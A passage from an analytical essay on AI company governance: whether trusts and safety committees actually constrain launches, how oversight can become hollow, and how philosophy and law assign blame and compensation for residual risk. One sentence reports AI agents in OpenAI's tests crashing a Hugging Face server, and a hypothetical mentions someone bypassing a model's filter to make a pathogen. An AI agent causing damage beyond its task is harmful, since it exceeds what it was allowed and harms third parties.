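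The change in wording is weak evidence of that. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, stated the goal of advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." That sentence did not mention safety either. OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have kept the word, since keeping it had no downside.

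The wording matters more because of OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, under which directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The scholar argues that it will be hard to hold them accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. A director who thought a model was unsafe could hardly have claimed under the old wording that releasing it served the mission, but under the new wording she could argue that its medical uses outweigh the danger, so that humanity benefits overall. The change gives a director who wants to launch only somewhat more room, because no one could sensibly call a catastrophe a benefit.

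*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who fund and build AI benefit from "decoys" that distract scholars, journalists and policymakers while the industry gathers wealth and power. A long dispute over one adverb could be such a decoy if it keeps people from asking who can stop a launch.

### How a structure becomes empty without deceit

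Metzinger accuses companies of starting ethical debates to delay laws. But sociologists have shown how a structure can be empty even when everyone involved means well.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because society expects a respectable organization to have them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. But formal rules often fit the work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organizations therefore let their daily work diverge from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Hospitals, for example, avoid data on cure rates and describe their job as treating patients rather than curing them.

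Decoupling depends on trust. Managers assume their staff are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value because everybody finds inspection unpleasant. Meyer and Rowan wrote that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the best way to get people to try hard.

Something similar could happen at Fenwick Labs, the invented company where a trust chooses most of the directors. Suppose its board requires a committee to approve a safety report before each launch. The engineers are busy and learn which phrases satisfy the committee. The committee's members respect the engineers and gradually stop asking for the test data. After three years, they have approved 30 reports, the last 20 without checking the data. No one at Fenwick has lied, and everyone would say the company takes safety seriously.

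The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a version of this process in American employment law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that discrimination law did not tell employers exactly what to do, so they created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show compliance. She and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped set the standard that judges applied to them. The first AI companies to adopt trusts and safety committees may likewise help set the standard for "responsible" AI, a term at least as vague as the requirements of discrimination law.

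The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec reached a similar conclusion about compliance programs, the codes of conduct and internal checks that companies use to prevent lawbreaking. American law treats companies more leniently if their programs are "effective." But her *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that the programs reduced misconduct. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and courts find it hard to tell the difference afterward. Krawiec thought most managers sincerely wanted to prevent violations, but she worried that the law rewarded the outward signs, so honest companies had to spend money on them too. If investors and legislators come to expect a safety committee, every AI company will have one, and outsiders will learn very little about a company from its presence.

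A structure can also fail when people follow it faithfully. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that research on decoupling had mostly studied organizations that ignore their own policies. Other organizations fully carry out policies that don't achieve their purpose. This is most likely in fields such as AI safety, where it is hard to see which measures produce which results. A company could run every test its policy requires and still release a dangerous model because the tests measure the wrong thing.

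Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company abandoned its commitments deliberately or drifted away from them. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressure let policy and practice separate for different reasons, some deliberately and others without planning to. The Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence* applies to AI companies Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift," which means the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal protection.

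A company can be guilty of ethics-washing even if its founders are sincere. They may want the public's trust and believe they deserve it, yet have a governance structure that changes nothing. People who defend Anthropic by vouching for its founders are addressing only a charge of hypocrisy. They still need to show that the trustees or directors could make the company do something it did not want to do.

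### What to ask about a mission lock

Wagner proposed six criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent oversight, clear reasons for decisions, and a statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. His criteria work well for a set of principles, but they don't cover whether anyone has ever used the oversight or what the company gave up as a result. A mission lock is supposed to hold even when breaking it would be more profitable, so it needs tests that concern money and power more directly.

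Outsiders can begin by asking whether the structure forbids anything profitable. If a rule never requires the company to give up profit, the company would have acted the same way without it. "Benefit humanity" rules out very little, whereas "do not release a model that fails this test" could cost billions of dollars. Marquis wants public benefit corporations to write specific, measurable goals into their governing documents, which would help. But companies may choose goals that are easy to measure, such as the energy a model uses, and leave out the dangers that are hardest to measure.

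Somebody also has to have the power to enforce the prohibition and a reason to use it. Shareholders who profit from a risky launch may have no reason to stop it. An official with a duty to the public has a better motive but may learn about the launch too late.

A prohibition is weak if it is easy to repeal, as the end of Anthropic's promise to pause showed. A rule that can be amended can still be a real constraint, but it has a serious weakness if the people who would profit from changing it can do so alone, by a simple majority and without notice.

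Overseers can depend on a company for their pay, appointment and information. Independence in one respect does not guarantee independence in the others. A trustee who owns no stock has no financial reason to approve a bad launch, but if she hears only what the chief executive tells her, she may approve one without knowing it is bad.

Even a well-informed committee needs staff. Part-time directors cannot read thousands of pages of test results, so they will probably rely on a summary written by the people who want to launch. Two or three experts who answer to the committee could ask for the raw data and take calls from worried engineers. Those experts should not depend on the chief executive for promotion.

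The best evidence that a power is real is that it has been used when doing so would lose the company money, and that the decision lasted. The loss matters because executives may be happy to let a committee delay a product that was not ready anyway. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 did not last, as he was reinstated within days.

Finally, outsiders need a way to check all this. Publishing everything would sometimes help attackers, and directors may speak less frankly if their words will be made public. Wagner accepts that independent oversight need not be public. An auditor with access to the records could confirm that every serious objection reached the committee without revealing what the objections were.

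Doing well on some of these tests should not make up for failing another. Suppose overseers hear about a dangerous launch 50% of the time, object in 60% of the cases they hear about, and prevail 80% of the time when they object. They then stop 24% of dangerous launches. Giving them complete legal power, so that every objection prevails, raises this only to 30%. Giving them better information instead, so that they hear about 90% of dangerous launches, raises it to 43%. Companies tend to advertise their overseers' legal powers, but in this example better information would help much more.

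The US Justice Department has its prosecutors ask comparable questions about a company's compliance program: whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The design question roughly covers what a governance structure forbids and who enforces it. The resources question covers independence and staff, and the practice question covers whether anyone has used the power to enforce it.

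The department's questions differ from these tests in two ways. Prosecutors can demand documents and interview employees, so they have less need to ask what outsiders can see. They also want companies to keep revising their compliance programs as they learn, whereas revision is one of the main dangers for a mission lock. A compliance program carries out laws that the company cannot repeal, but a company's safety policy may contain the only rule there is, so revising the policy can abolish the rule.

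Krawiec's criticism also applies to the department's questions. A company with good lawyers can answer the first two with policies, budgets and organization charts. What happens in practice deserves the most weight, but a single failure should not settle the matter. Under the federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec quotes, failing to prevent one offense does not by itself make a program ineffective. The same standard is fair to AI companies, since even an excellent committee will sometimes miss something.

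### The tests applied

The table below applies the tests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which has no mission lock.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the structure forbid anything profitable? | Yes: directors may not weigh profit on safety questions | Only in narrow cases, under a safety policy | No |
| Who can enforce it? | The safety committee, the Foundation's board and two attorneys general | The Trust, by replacing directors, and shareholders with enough stock, by suing | Nobody, since there is no binding mission |
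| Who can amend it? | The company, but the attorneys general could object if it broke the agreement | The board, for the safety policy; unknown for some of the Trust's powers | Nothing binding to amend |
| Are the overseers independent? | Partly: two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board | In pay and largely in appointment; unknown for information | No comparable overseers |
| Do they have their own staff? | No public evidence of any | Unknown | No comparable overseers |
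| Have they used their power at a cost? | They formally requested two delays; cost unknown | No public case | No comparable overseers |
| Can outsiders see this? | In part, mainly through court testimony | Very little | Very little |

OpenAI does better on the tests about stopping a particular launch, and Anthropic does better on financial independence. Neither company has shown that its overseers have enough staff to find problems for themselves. Such staff would cost very little compared with training a model.

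This evidence does not justify calling either structure pure ethics-washing or a proven constraint. OpenAI's committee has used its power at least twice, and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors over whom investors have no say. But Anthropic in particular is asking for a lot of trust, because outsiders cannot fill in the most important cells in its column.

Google's column doesn't mean Google behaves worse. Its employees won a real concession over the Pentagon's drone contract in 2018, but they had no formal power to insist on it, so outsiders can't count on the same result next time. A company with no mission lock can't use one for ethics-washing, but it can still engage in ethics-washing by boasting about its principles or its advisers.

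### What an unused veto means

Suppose a safety committee with the power to veto launches has reviewed 20 and never objected. The veto may be worthless because the committee's members have been captured, meaning that they have come to share the interests of the people they supervise. Or it may be effective because executives are so sure the committee would reject a reckless plan that they never submit one.

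A lack of rejections is weaker evidence that a committee is captured if executives adapt their plans to its views. Suppose a strict committee would reject one plan in ten if executives ignored its views, but only one in a hundred if they took them into account, and a captured committee would reject none. An observer who initially thinks the committee is equally likely to be strict or captured should then revise her estimate as follows.

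| How executives behave | Chance that a strict committee approves all 20 plans | Revised chance that the committee is strict |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the committee's views | 12% | 11% |
| They take its views into account | 82% | 45% |

A lack of vetoes is strong evidence that the committee has been captured if executives ignore its views, but it is evidence of almost nothing if they change their plans in advance to avoid a veto. Counting vetoes therefore won't settle the question, so outsiders need evidence about what happened before the committee voted.

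Early drafts of launch plans would be the most direct evidence. If executives added two months of testing because they expected the committee to demand it, the committee affected the launch without intervening. Emails and calendars can show this, but outsiders usually see them only in lawsuits. An auditor could also trace how far each serious staff objection from the past year got. If most never got past a middle manager, the committee probably stayed silent because it didn't know about them rather than because it was satisfied.

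Outsiders can also look at what happens when the committee's membership changes. If a strict member leaves and executives immediately become bolder, she was probably deterring them. If nothing changes, either the committee had little influence or the remaining members are just as strict. A researcher with access to Anthropic's plans could compare the launches the company proposed before, during and after the months when one of the Trust's seats was empty, although a few launches would not prove much.

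A company could also test its oversight committee by having an auditor submit realistic safety files that contain serious flaws, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons. The members would agree to the tests in general but get no warning of each one. If they caught the flaws in eight files out of ten, outsiders would have good evidence that they were paying attention, even if they had never blocked a real launch. The tests would not show whether members would defy the chief executive when billions of dollars were at stake.

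A veto that overseers have used can also mislead outsiders. Executives might welcome a two-week delay that costs nothing and makes the committee look powerful. The two delays that OpenAI's committee requested are hard to judge because their length and cost are unknown.

Governance structures with little formal power sometimes still constrain a company. A chief executive may consistently follow the advice of a panel that has no legal power, because she trusts its judgment or fears that its members will resign in public. The panel then changes what the company does, and a critic who looked only at its legal powers would miss this. But she can stop following its advice at any time, and her successor may not follow it at all.

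Most of the evidence that would distinguish a binding constraint from ethics-washing is inside the companies, but they could publish some of it at little risk, because it would not tell an attacker how to misuse a model. Once a year, each company could state how many launches its overseers reviewed, how many staff objections reached them, how often they asked for more information or a delay, and how many days those delays lasted. An outside auditor could check the figures against the company's records.

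## Is a well-governed company less to blame for the risks it still imposes?

If an AI company's trust is independent, well informed and sincere, it can make the company less to blame for the dangers the company still imposes, but only if the trust influenced the decision in question. The trust cannot make a release permissible unless it makes the release safer or fairer, and it doesn't reduce what the company owes to victims.

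Fenwick Labs, the invented company whose trust elects most of its directors, has a rival, Marlow AI, which is also invented and has no trust. The two companies are about to release equally useful models. Each release has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, so it gives the average person an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Both companies know these figures, and the people at risk have not consented.

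Permissibility concerns whether a company may release the model, culpability concerns how much blame it deserves if it does, and remedial duty concerns what it must do to put things right if people die. These questions can have different answers. A driver who swerves through a farmer's fence to avoid a child acts permissibly and deserves no blame, but he should still pay for the fence.

### How a company can deserve blame

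Nobody blames an avalanche for killing people, because it did not decide anything. The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies do decide things. Each has what he called an internal decision structure, with a chart of who reports to whom and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote, but if they follow the company's procedures and policies, the decision is Gulf's, made for Gulf's own reasons.

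Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more formal argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They showed that a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three Fenwick directors agree that the model is safe enough to release only if its filter works and monitoring can catch whatever the filter misses.

| | Does the filter work? | Can monitoring catch the rest? | Release? |
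|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If Fenwick's rules tell the board to vote on the two safety questions and act on the answers, the company will release a model that two of the three directors would have held back. Adding up the directors' individual views therefore does not explain the release. List and Pettit think a group can be responsible if it faces a moral choice, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it does, and Fenwick meets all three conditions.

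Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, objected that a company acts only through people, so those people are the ones responsible. He also worried that blaming the company lets them escape blame. List and Pettit can reply that we may blame both the company and its people. Someone who agrees with Velasquez can still ask whether Fenwick's governance reduces the blame its leaders deserve, and most of what follows applies to those leaders too.

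On French's account, the trust is part of how Fenwick forms its intentions, much as a person's scruples are part of how she forms hers. So it is fair to consider the trust when judging Fenwick. But a character trait affects blame for an act only if it influenced the act. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while texting is no less to blame because she is normally careful, since she wasn't being careful at the time.

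### Is the release permissible?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that philosophers built most moral theories around acts with known outcomes, and that these theories handle risk badly. Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. If any chance counts, nobody may drive a car through a town. If only larger chances count, the theory needs a cutoff, which we can't derive from the idea of a right.

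Utilitarians usually multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. By that method, each release causes 800,000 deaths on average, with or without the trust, and it is permissible only if no alternative would do more good overall.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives two reasons to doubt this method. First, averages are a reliable guide only over many similar decisions. A seat belt law that should save 100 lives a year will save roughly that many, but no number of other decisions can make up for a nuclear war. Second, adding up harms ignores who suffers them. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance. Venting would kill ten people on average and the repair fewer than one, but Hansson thinks a rational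 person could still refuse to sacrifice the repairman.

Hansson instead starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for a rule about when one may override it. He rejects several candidates:

- The benefits to anyone outweigh the risk. This would let a factory endanger its neighbors to enrich people elsewhere.
- The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk. This would ban driving, since most strangers' car trips do nothing for her.
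- People expose one another to the same risk, and each gains overall. This allows driving, but it doesn't let two towns accept pollution from different factories when each uses what the other makes.
- The risk belongs to a social system that works to her advantage. This would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

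He therefore adds a fairness requirement. A person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

On Hansson's view, a mission lock could affect whether imposing a risk is permissible, without reducing the risk, by changing who benefits. Suppose Fenwick were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, and gave 5% of its stock to everyone in the world, or about $9 per person. Someone who accepted that amount for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying would be valuing her life at about $94,000. She might gain much more from medical discoveries made with Fenwick's model, but she would get the same discoveries from Marlow's. A trust that elects directors gives her nothing extra unless those directors share the gains.

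Hansson's rule doesn't specify how equal a system must be to count as equitable, but it places the burden of proof on the company. Fenwick would have to explain to a particular farmer in Malawi why the whole arrangement is fair to her, and citing large total benefits would not be enough.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is more permissive. Frick asks whether a policy can be justified to each person given her chances beforehand. Suppose a virus will otherwise kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full protection, but about 1,000 children would get no protection and die. Frick thinks doctors may choose the second vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. An AI company could argue that a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth taking if the model gives everyone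 a larger chance of a cure for a fatal disease. But this argument works only if the cures will reach everyone at risk, and Marlow can make it too.

Frick adds that each stage of a risky process must be justifiable to everyone it affects. Otherwise, a lottery could justify lethal medical experiments on whoever it picked, because before the draw everyone might expect to gain from the research. Under this condition, if people in one city began to fall ill after a launch, Fenwick could not justify continuing to sell the model by saying that the release had been a good bet for them a month earlier.

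In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that an unjustified risk wrongs people even if it never harms them. He compares it to a trap, which removes the safe option of stepping in a certain place even if nobody steps there. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, counters with the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient chooses to do. In Simons's view, the surgeon has wronged the patient, but not by making any of his choices less safe. Anthony Sebok, also writing in Jotwell, found an earlier version of Oberdiek's argument inadequate.

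The sponge is a good objection to Oberdiek's explanation of why risk is wrong, but not to his account of how to measure risk. He thinks people must use the evidence that a reasonable person would gather, so Marlow could not lower its 1% figure by skipping tests. They must also describe the risk in its gravest form. A mine owner in West Virginia must consider the danger to miners, not the average danger to everyone in coal country. Fenwick's 1-in-10,000 figure is a world average, and nurses might face ten times that risk. On Oberdiek's view, Fenwick would need to justify the release to the nurses. Simons points out that it is unclear how far to take this, since miners who are careless or in poor health face a higher risk than the typical miner.

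If the trust changes neither the risk nor the distribution of benefits, then under each of these theories Fenwick's and Marlow's releases are either both permissible or both wrong.

### Does the trust reduce blame?

Even if both releases are wrong, Fenwick might deserve less blame. The best reason to think so is how each company would have acted if the danger had been greater. Suppose Fenwick's directors would have stopped the release at a 2% chance of catastrophe, while Marlow would have gone ahead at 10%. The two companies did the same thing, but Marlow gives less weight to strangers' lives. Many philosophers think blame depends on the quality of an agent's will, roughly how much regard it has for others, and on their view Marlow is more to blame.

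Others think we should blame agents only for what they did. Imagine two equally drunk men who drive home along the same road, but only one would have driven with his children in the car. We might think worse of him as a father, but it seems odd to blame him more for tonight's drive, when his children weren't there. People who share this intuition will not blame Fenwick less because it would have shown restraint at 2%. I do not see how learning more about corporate governance could settle this disagreement.

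Due care is a weaker defense because it rebuts only a charge of carelessness, which means failing to look for a danger or to take reasonable precautions against it. Fenwick looked and took precautions, but then deliberately imposed the danger that remained. Similarly, a driver who has his brakes checked every month still deserves blame if he knowingly runs a red light.

A stricter view gives governance credit only for the danger it removes. If the trust's demands cut Fenwick's risk from 4% to 1%, they saved an expected 2.4 million lives. But if Marlow's engineers reached 1% without a trust, the public is just as safe with Marlow. This view seems right about whether imposing the risk is permissible, but it is less convincing about blame, because two people can impose the same risk for different reasons. A nurse who gives a dangerous drug because it is the patient's best chance is less to blame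 than one who gives the same drug hoping it will kill the patient.

The two companies may also impose different risks over time. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, ten releases carry a total risk of about 9.6%. If Fenwick's directors stop after three, its total risk is about 3%. Someone who counts only the remaining danger should therefore credit the trust for the releases that never happened, even if it made no difference to this one.

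Critics can also argue that the trust makes Fenwick more culpable, because it proves that the company understood the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a brick from a high building at someone with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. On the critics' argument, Fenwick is like someone who checks, sees a crowd and throws the brick anyway.

But Marlow also knew about the crowd. The trust is only more evidence of what Fenwick knew, and it is often unnecessary, since a company like Anthropic describes the danger to its own investors. Nor should Marlow be blamed less if it had avoided finding out, because companies could then avoid blame by testing less. The philosophers Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, judge recklessness by the evidence one can reasonably require an agent to have. By that standard, a company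 that skips an obvious test is responsible for what the test would have shown.

The trust would make Fenwick more blameworthy if its directors had objected and executives had bypassed them. Fenwick could not then claim an honest misjudgment, because it had ignored the people it appointed to prevent one.

### Can a company pay for its risks by giving away the profits?

Another moral alibi a company might offer is that nobody is getting rich from the danger. It could cap its investors' returns, or its founders could give their money away. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which would make the gifts worth about $21 billion. The company's value has since risen several times over. Amodei was worried about "a level of wealth concentration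 that will break society" and was not offering the money as payment for the risks of AI, but somebody else might defend the company that way.

Whether that defense works depends on what the money does. Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a good deed can cancel out a risky one. They were mainly interested in carbon offsets, but their examples involve boaters whose motors release a toxin into a river and endanger a town downstream. Their reasoning extends to AI companies roughly as follows.

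| What the boater does | Does it cancel the risk? | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds | Yes | Reduce everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic by as much as its model increases it |
| Removes toxin from a different river | No | Pay for schools or malaria nets |
| Removes toxin that the town had already hired him to remove | No | Pay for safeguards it already owed |
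| Pays a neighbor to cancel his own boat trip | No | Pay a rival not to release a similar model |

A boater who cleans the same river leaves nobody in more danger than before. A boater who cleans a different river still endangers one town while protecting another, and Barry and Cullity don't see how the benefit to the second town could justify the risk to the first. Most philanthropy, however much good it does, likewise helps people other than those put at risk.

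Barry and Cullity also give no credit for paying a neighbor to stay home, because the boater replaces someone else's wrongful trip with his own. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, allows one exception. If the boater could have made his trip permissible by removing the toxin for $100, he may pay his neighbor $100 to stay home instead. But if nobody can remove the toxin, Berkey agrees that paying the neighbor does not justify the trip. AI companies are in that position if they don't know how to eliminate the danger, so even Berkey's view would not let them justify their own risks by preventing someone else's.

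Some of the founders' money could go to pandemic defenses, which would be like cleaning the same river. To cancel Fenwick's risk, the gifts would need to reduce each person's chance of dying in a pandemic by as much as the release increases it, and do so in time. Barry and Cullity admit that carbon offsets usually take effect after the emissions, but a one-year delay matters little when the emissions stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. By their calculation, a lifetime of emissions causes an expected loss of six months of life, and offsetting with that delay cuts the loss to about four hours. A pandemic could begin a month after a release, and philanthropists often give their money away over decades, so their gifts could come too late.

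*Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* is more sympathetic to the philanthropist. It argues that someone who has wrongly endangered people who are unjustly well off may have better uses for limited money than compensating them, such as fighting malaria in poor countries. But this argument is about what to do after wronging people, so it doesn't permit wronging them. It also offers little defense to an AI company, because a pandemic would threaten the poor as well as the rich.

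Giving away profits may still make a founder less blameworthy by showing a better motive. Hansson says it matters whether someone risks another person's life to make a fortune for himself. A founder who will give away most of the proceeds has less selfish reasons for a risky launch, though on the Forbes figures each Anthropic founder would still keep about $740 million, and he may also want power or a place in history. Even a sincere wish to cure diseases with the money would not make it acceptable to endanger people who get none of the cures.

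### When everyone relied on somebody else

In a large company, almost anyone can say that stopping a bad decision was somebody else's job. Fenwick's engineers relied on the safety committee to reject a dangerous model. The committee relied on the engineers' report, the directors relied on the committee, and the chief executive relied on the directors. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials.

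Thompson rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming only the organization. He thought each person was responsible for what she contributed and for what she knew or should have known. Blame is also not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If two guards each leave a gate unlocked because they expect the other to check it, neither is only half to blame.

Relying on others is sometimes a good excuse. An engineer has done her part if she reported everything she knew and had good reason to think the committee would read it, but not if she kept quiet about her doubts because she was sure the committee would notice the problem. Similarly, a director who approves a release on the committee's advice can reasonably trust its expertise, but he can't reasonably assume that it saw the test results if he never asked.

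Good governance can make this problem worse by giving everyone more people to rely on. Suppose Fenwick has three reviewers, each of whom would catch 80% of serious flaws if nobody else were checking. If their mistakes are independent, less than 1% of serious flaws will get past all three. But if each reviewer is less careful because the others are checking too, and catches only 40%, about 22% will get past them, slightly more than the 20% that would get past one careful reviewer at Marlow.

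Safety engineers know this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. All three are much more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent, because one fire could destroy them all. Engineers also learned from the *Titanic* that improving early barriers helps little if people then neglect later ones, in that case the lifeboats.

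Thompson later argued that some people should be responsible for how an organization is designed, as well as for the decisions it makes. This approach makes sense when everyone in a company relied on someone else for understandable reasons. If Fenwick's safety committee never saw the raw test data, the founders and directors who set it up should explain why. They cannot cite the committee as an excuse if they gave it no means of doing its job.

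### What the companies owe if people die

If the catastrophe happens, a victim's family loses as much whether Fenwick or Marlow caused it. It would be strange to offer the family less compensation because the company had excellent trustees.

Simons points out that a company can have a duty to compensate people even if it should not have acted differently. Someone who thinks the release was a reasonable gamble can still think the company should pay the people it harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories like Frick's do not easily explain why the company should pay. If the release was justified to each person by her chances beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint she has if she is then harmed. This looks like a weakness in the theories rather than a reason to leave victims uncompensated. Nothing in these theories makes a victim's claim depend on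 who elects the company's directors.

The larger problem is that neither company could pay. Even if Fenwick were worth $1.5 trillion and could sell everything at that price after causing a pandemic, it would have $18,750 for each of the 80 million dead and nothing for the survivors. Companies sometimes defend a risky activity by promising to compensate anyone they harm, but Fenwick cannot honestly make that promise. This is a reason to think the release itself is wrong, and a good trust would raise it before the launch.

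Companies owe more than money for the harm they cause. French argued in 1984 that a company that causes harm, even by accident, must change the practices that led to it. If it doesn't, it also becomes responsible for the original harm. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack might be an example. The company patched the server its agents had crashed and then resumed the tests. If OpenAI could have seen that the patch was inadequate, French's principle would make it more responsible for the earlier crash too. Independent overseers can help a company make such changes because they are less embarrassed to admit that the old practices failed.

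Apologies do depend on culpability. A driver who kills someone through no fault of his own should express regret, but a reckless driver should admit that he did wrong. If Fenwick is less culpable than Marlow, it may have less to admit in its apology. But it should still say plainly that it knew about the 1% chance and took it.

### Where the theories agree

How much the trust matters depends on what it did before the release. The table compares Fenwick with Marlow in four cases, assuming that Marlow's risk stays at 1% and that the trust did not change who benefits.

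| What Fenwick's trust or its directors did | Is the release easier to justify? | Is Fenwick less culpable? | Does Fenwick owe victims less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard about the danger | No | No | No |
| Objected, but executives went around them | No | No, and probably more | No |
| Studied the danger and approved the release | No | Disputed | No |
| Cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% | Yes, though it may still be wrong | Yes, other things being equal | No, though harm is less likely |

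The theories disagree about whether either company may release its model, but they agree on the comparisons in the permissibility column. A utilitarian counts the same expected deaths for both companies, Frick finds the same chances for each person, and Hansson finds the same distribution of risks and benefits. Even if the risk were cut to 0.1%, the release might still be impermissible, since it would cause 80,000 deaths on average.

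The disputed case probably matters most for real companies, because a sincere, well-run mission lock would often look like this. Whether Fenwick deserves less blame there depends partly on whether we should judge it by what it would have done if the risk had been higher. If so, Fenwick needs evidence that its directors would have stopped, such as a limit they set before they saw the test results or an earlier release they refused even though refusing hurt the company.

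## How does the law treat a company that caused harm despite good safeguards?

Suppose somebody gets around the filter on Fenwick's model, makes a pathogen with the model's help, and kills people. Fenwick can prove that it tested the model carefully and that a sincere safety committee approved the release. Under an approach like British bribery law's, that proof could clear the company. Under one like the American sentencing rules, it could reduce the fine, and under one like the law on blasting and similar activities, it would make no difference. Bribery law and sentencing rules deal with punishment, while the law on blasting deals with compensation. A company's safeguards could therefore reduce its fine even if it still had to compensate its victims in full.

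### Safeguards as a full defense

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits a crime if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if no director knew. The company has a complete defense if it can prove it had "adequate procedures" for preventing bribery. Official guidance recommends procedures in proportion to the risk, commitment from senior managers, risk assessments, checks on business partners, training, and regular reviews. It also states that no procedures will stop every bribe.

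Without this defense, a company might prefer not to look for bribery, because a thorough search would probably find some and each discovery could lead to a conviction. The company has to prove the defense because it knows its own controls far better than a prosecutor does.

The defense can be hard to win. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, tried it in 2018 after its managing director had arranged bribes, which the company reported to the police. It argued that its general rules on honesty and its financial controls were adequate for such a small business, but the jury convicted it.

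This rule comes closest to making good governance a complete alibi, but section 7 concerns a crime that somebody else committed and the company tried to prevent. The comparison with Fenwick would be fair if an engineer had secretly switched off the filter, but it is much weaker if the board knew about the remaining danger and approved the release. Similarly, under British law, if a senior manager pays a bribe within the scope of her authority, the company itself can be guilty of bribery, and adequate procedures are no defense to that charge.

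### Safeguards as a reason for a smaller fine

Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines when they fine a convicted company. They start with a base fine, which depends on the seriousness of the crime, the company's gain or the victims' loss. They then work out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every organization and drops by 3 if the company had an effective compliance program. The final score determines the minimum and maximum multiples of the base fine.

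With a base fine of $10 million, the ranges are as follows.

| Situation | Score | Multiples of the base fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
| Effective compliance program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Effective program, and the company reports itself, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| Senior staff took part, in a company with at least 5,000 employees | 10 | 2 to 4 | $20–40 million |

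A good program therefore cuts the fine by 60%, but the company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime to the authorities after learning of it. It usually also loses the reduction if senior staff took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately avoided finding out about it. In a large company, their involvement also adds 5 points, so companies with the same program could be fined $4 million or $40 million.

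A company can keep the reduction even if senior staff were involved in the crime, provided it meets four conditions. The people who run the compliance program must report directly to the board or one of its committees, and none of them can be involved in the crime. The program must have caught the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

Courts had given the reduction to only 11 of the 4,946 organizations they had sentenced since 1992, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (US Sentencing Commission, 2022). Good programs may still help companies, because prosecutors ask about a company's program before deciding whether to charge it, and many companies with good programs may never reach a sentencing hearing.

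A lighter penalty for a company with good safeguards makes sense when the purpose is to punish. The company has still committed a crime, but a court can distinguish a company that tried to prevent the crime from one that encouraged it. The moral argument that a careful company deserves less blame works the same way. For an AI company, this is only a partial alibi, and it applies only where there is a crime to punish, which may not be the case because releasing a dangerous model isn't a federal crime in itself.

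### Safeguards that make no difference

A demolition company that injures a neighbor with flying rock normally has to pay, however carefully it set the explosives. Lawyers call this strict liability. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies it to physical harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement* is a summary of American law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under Section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

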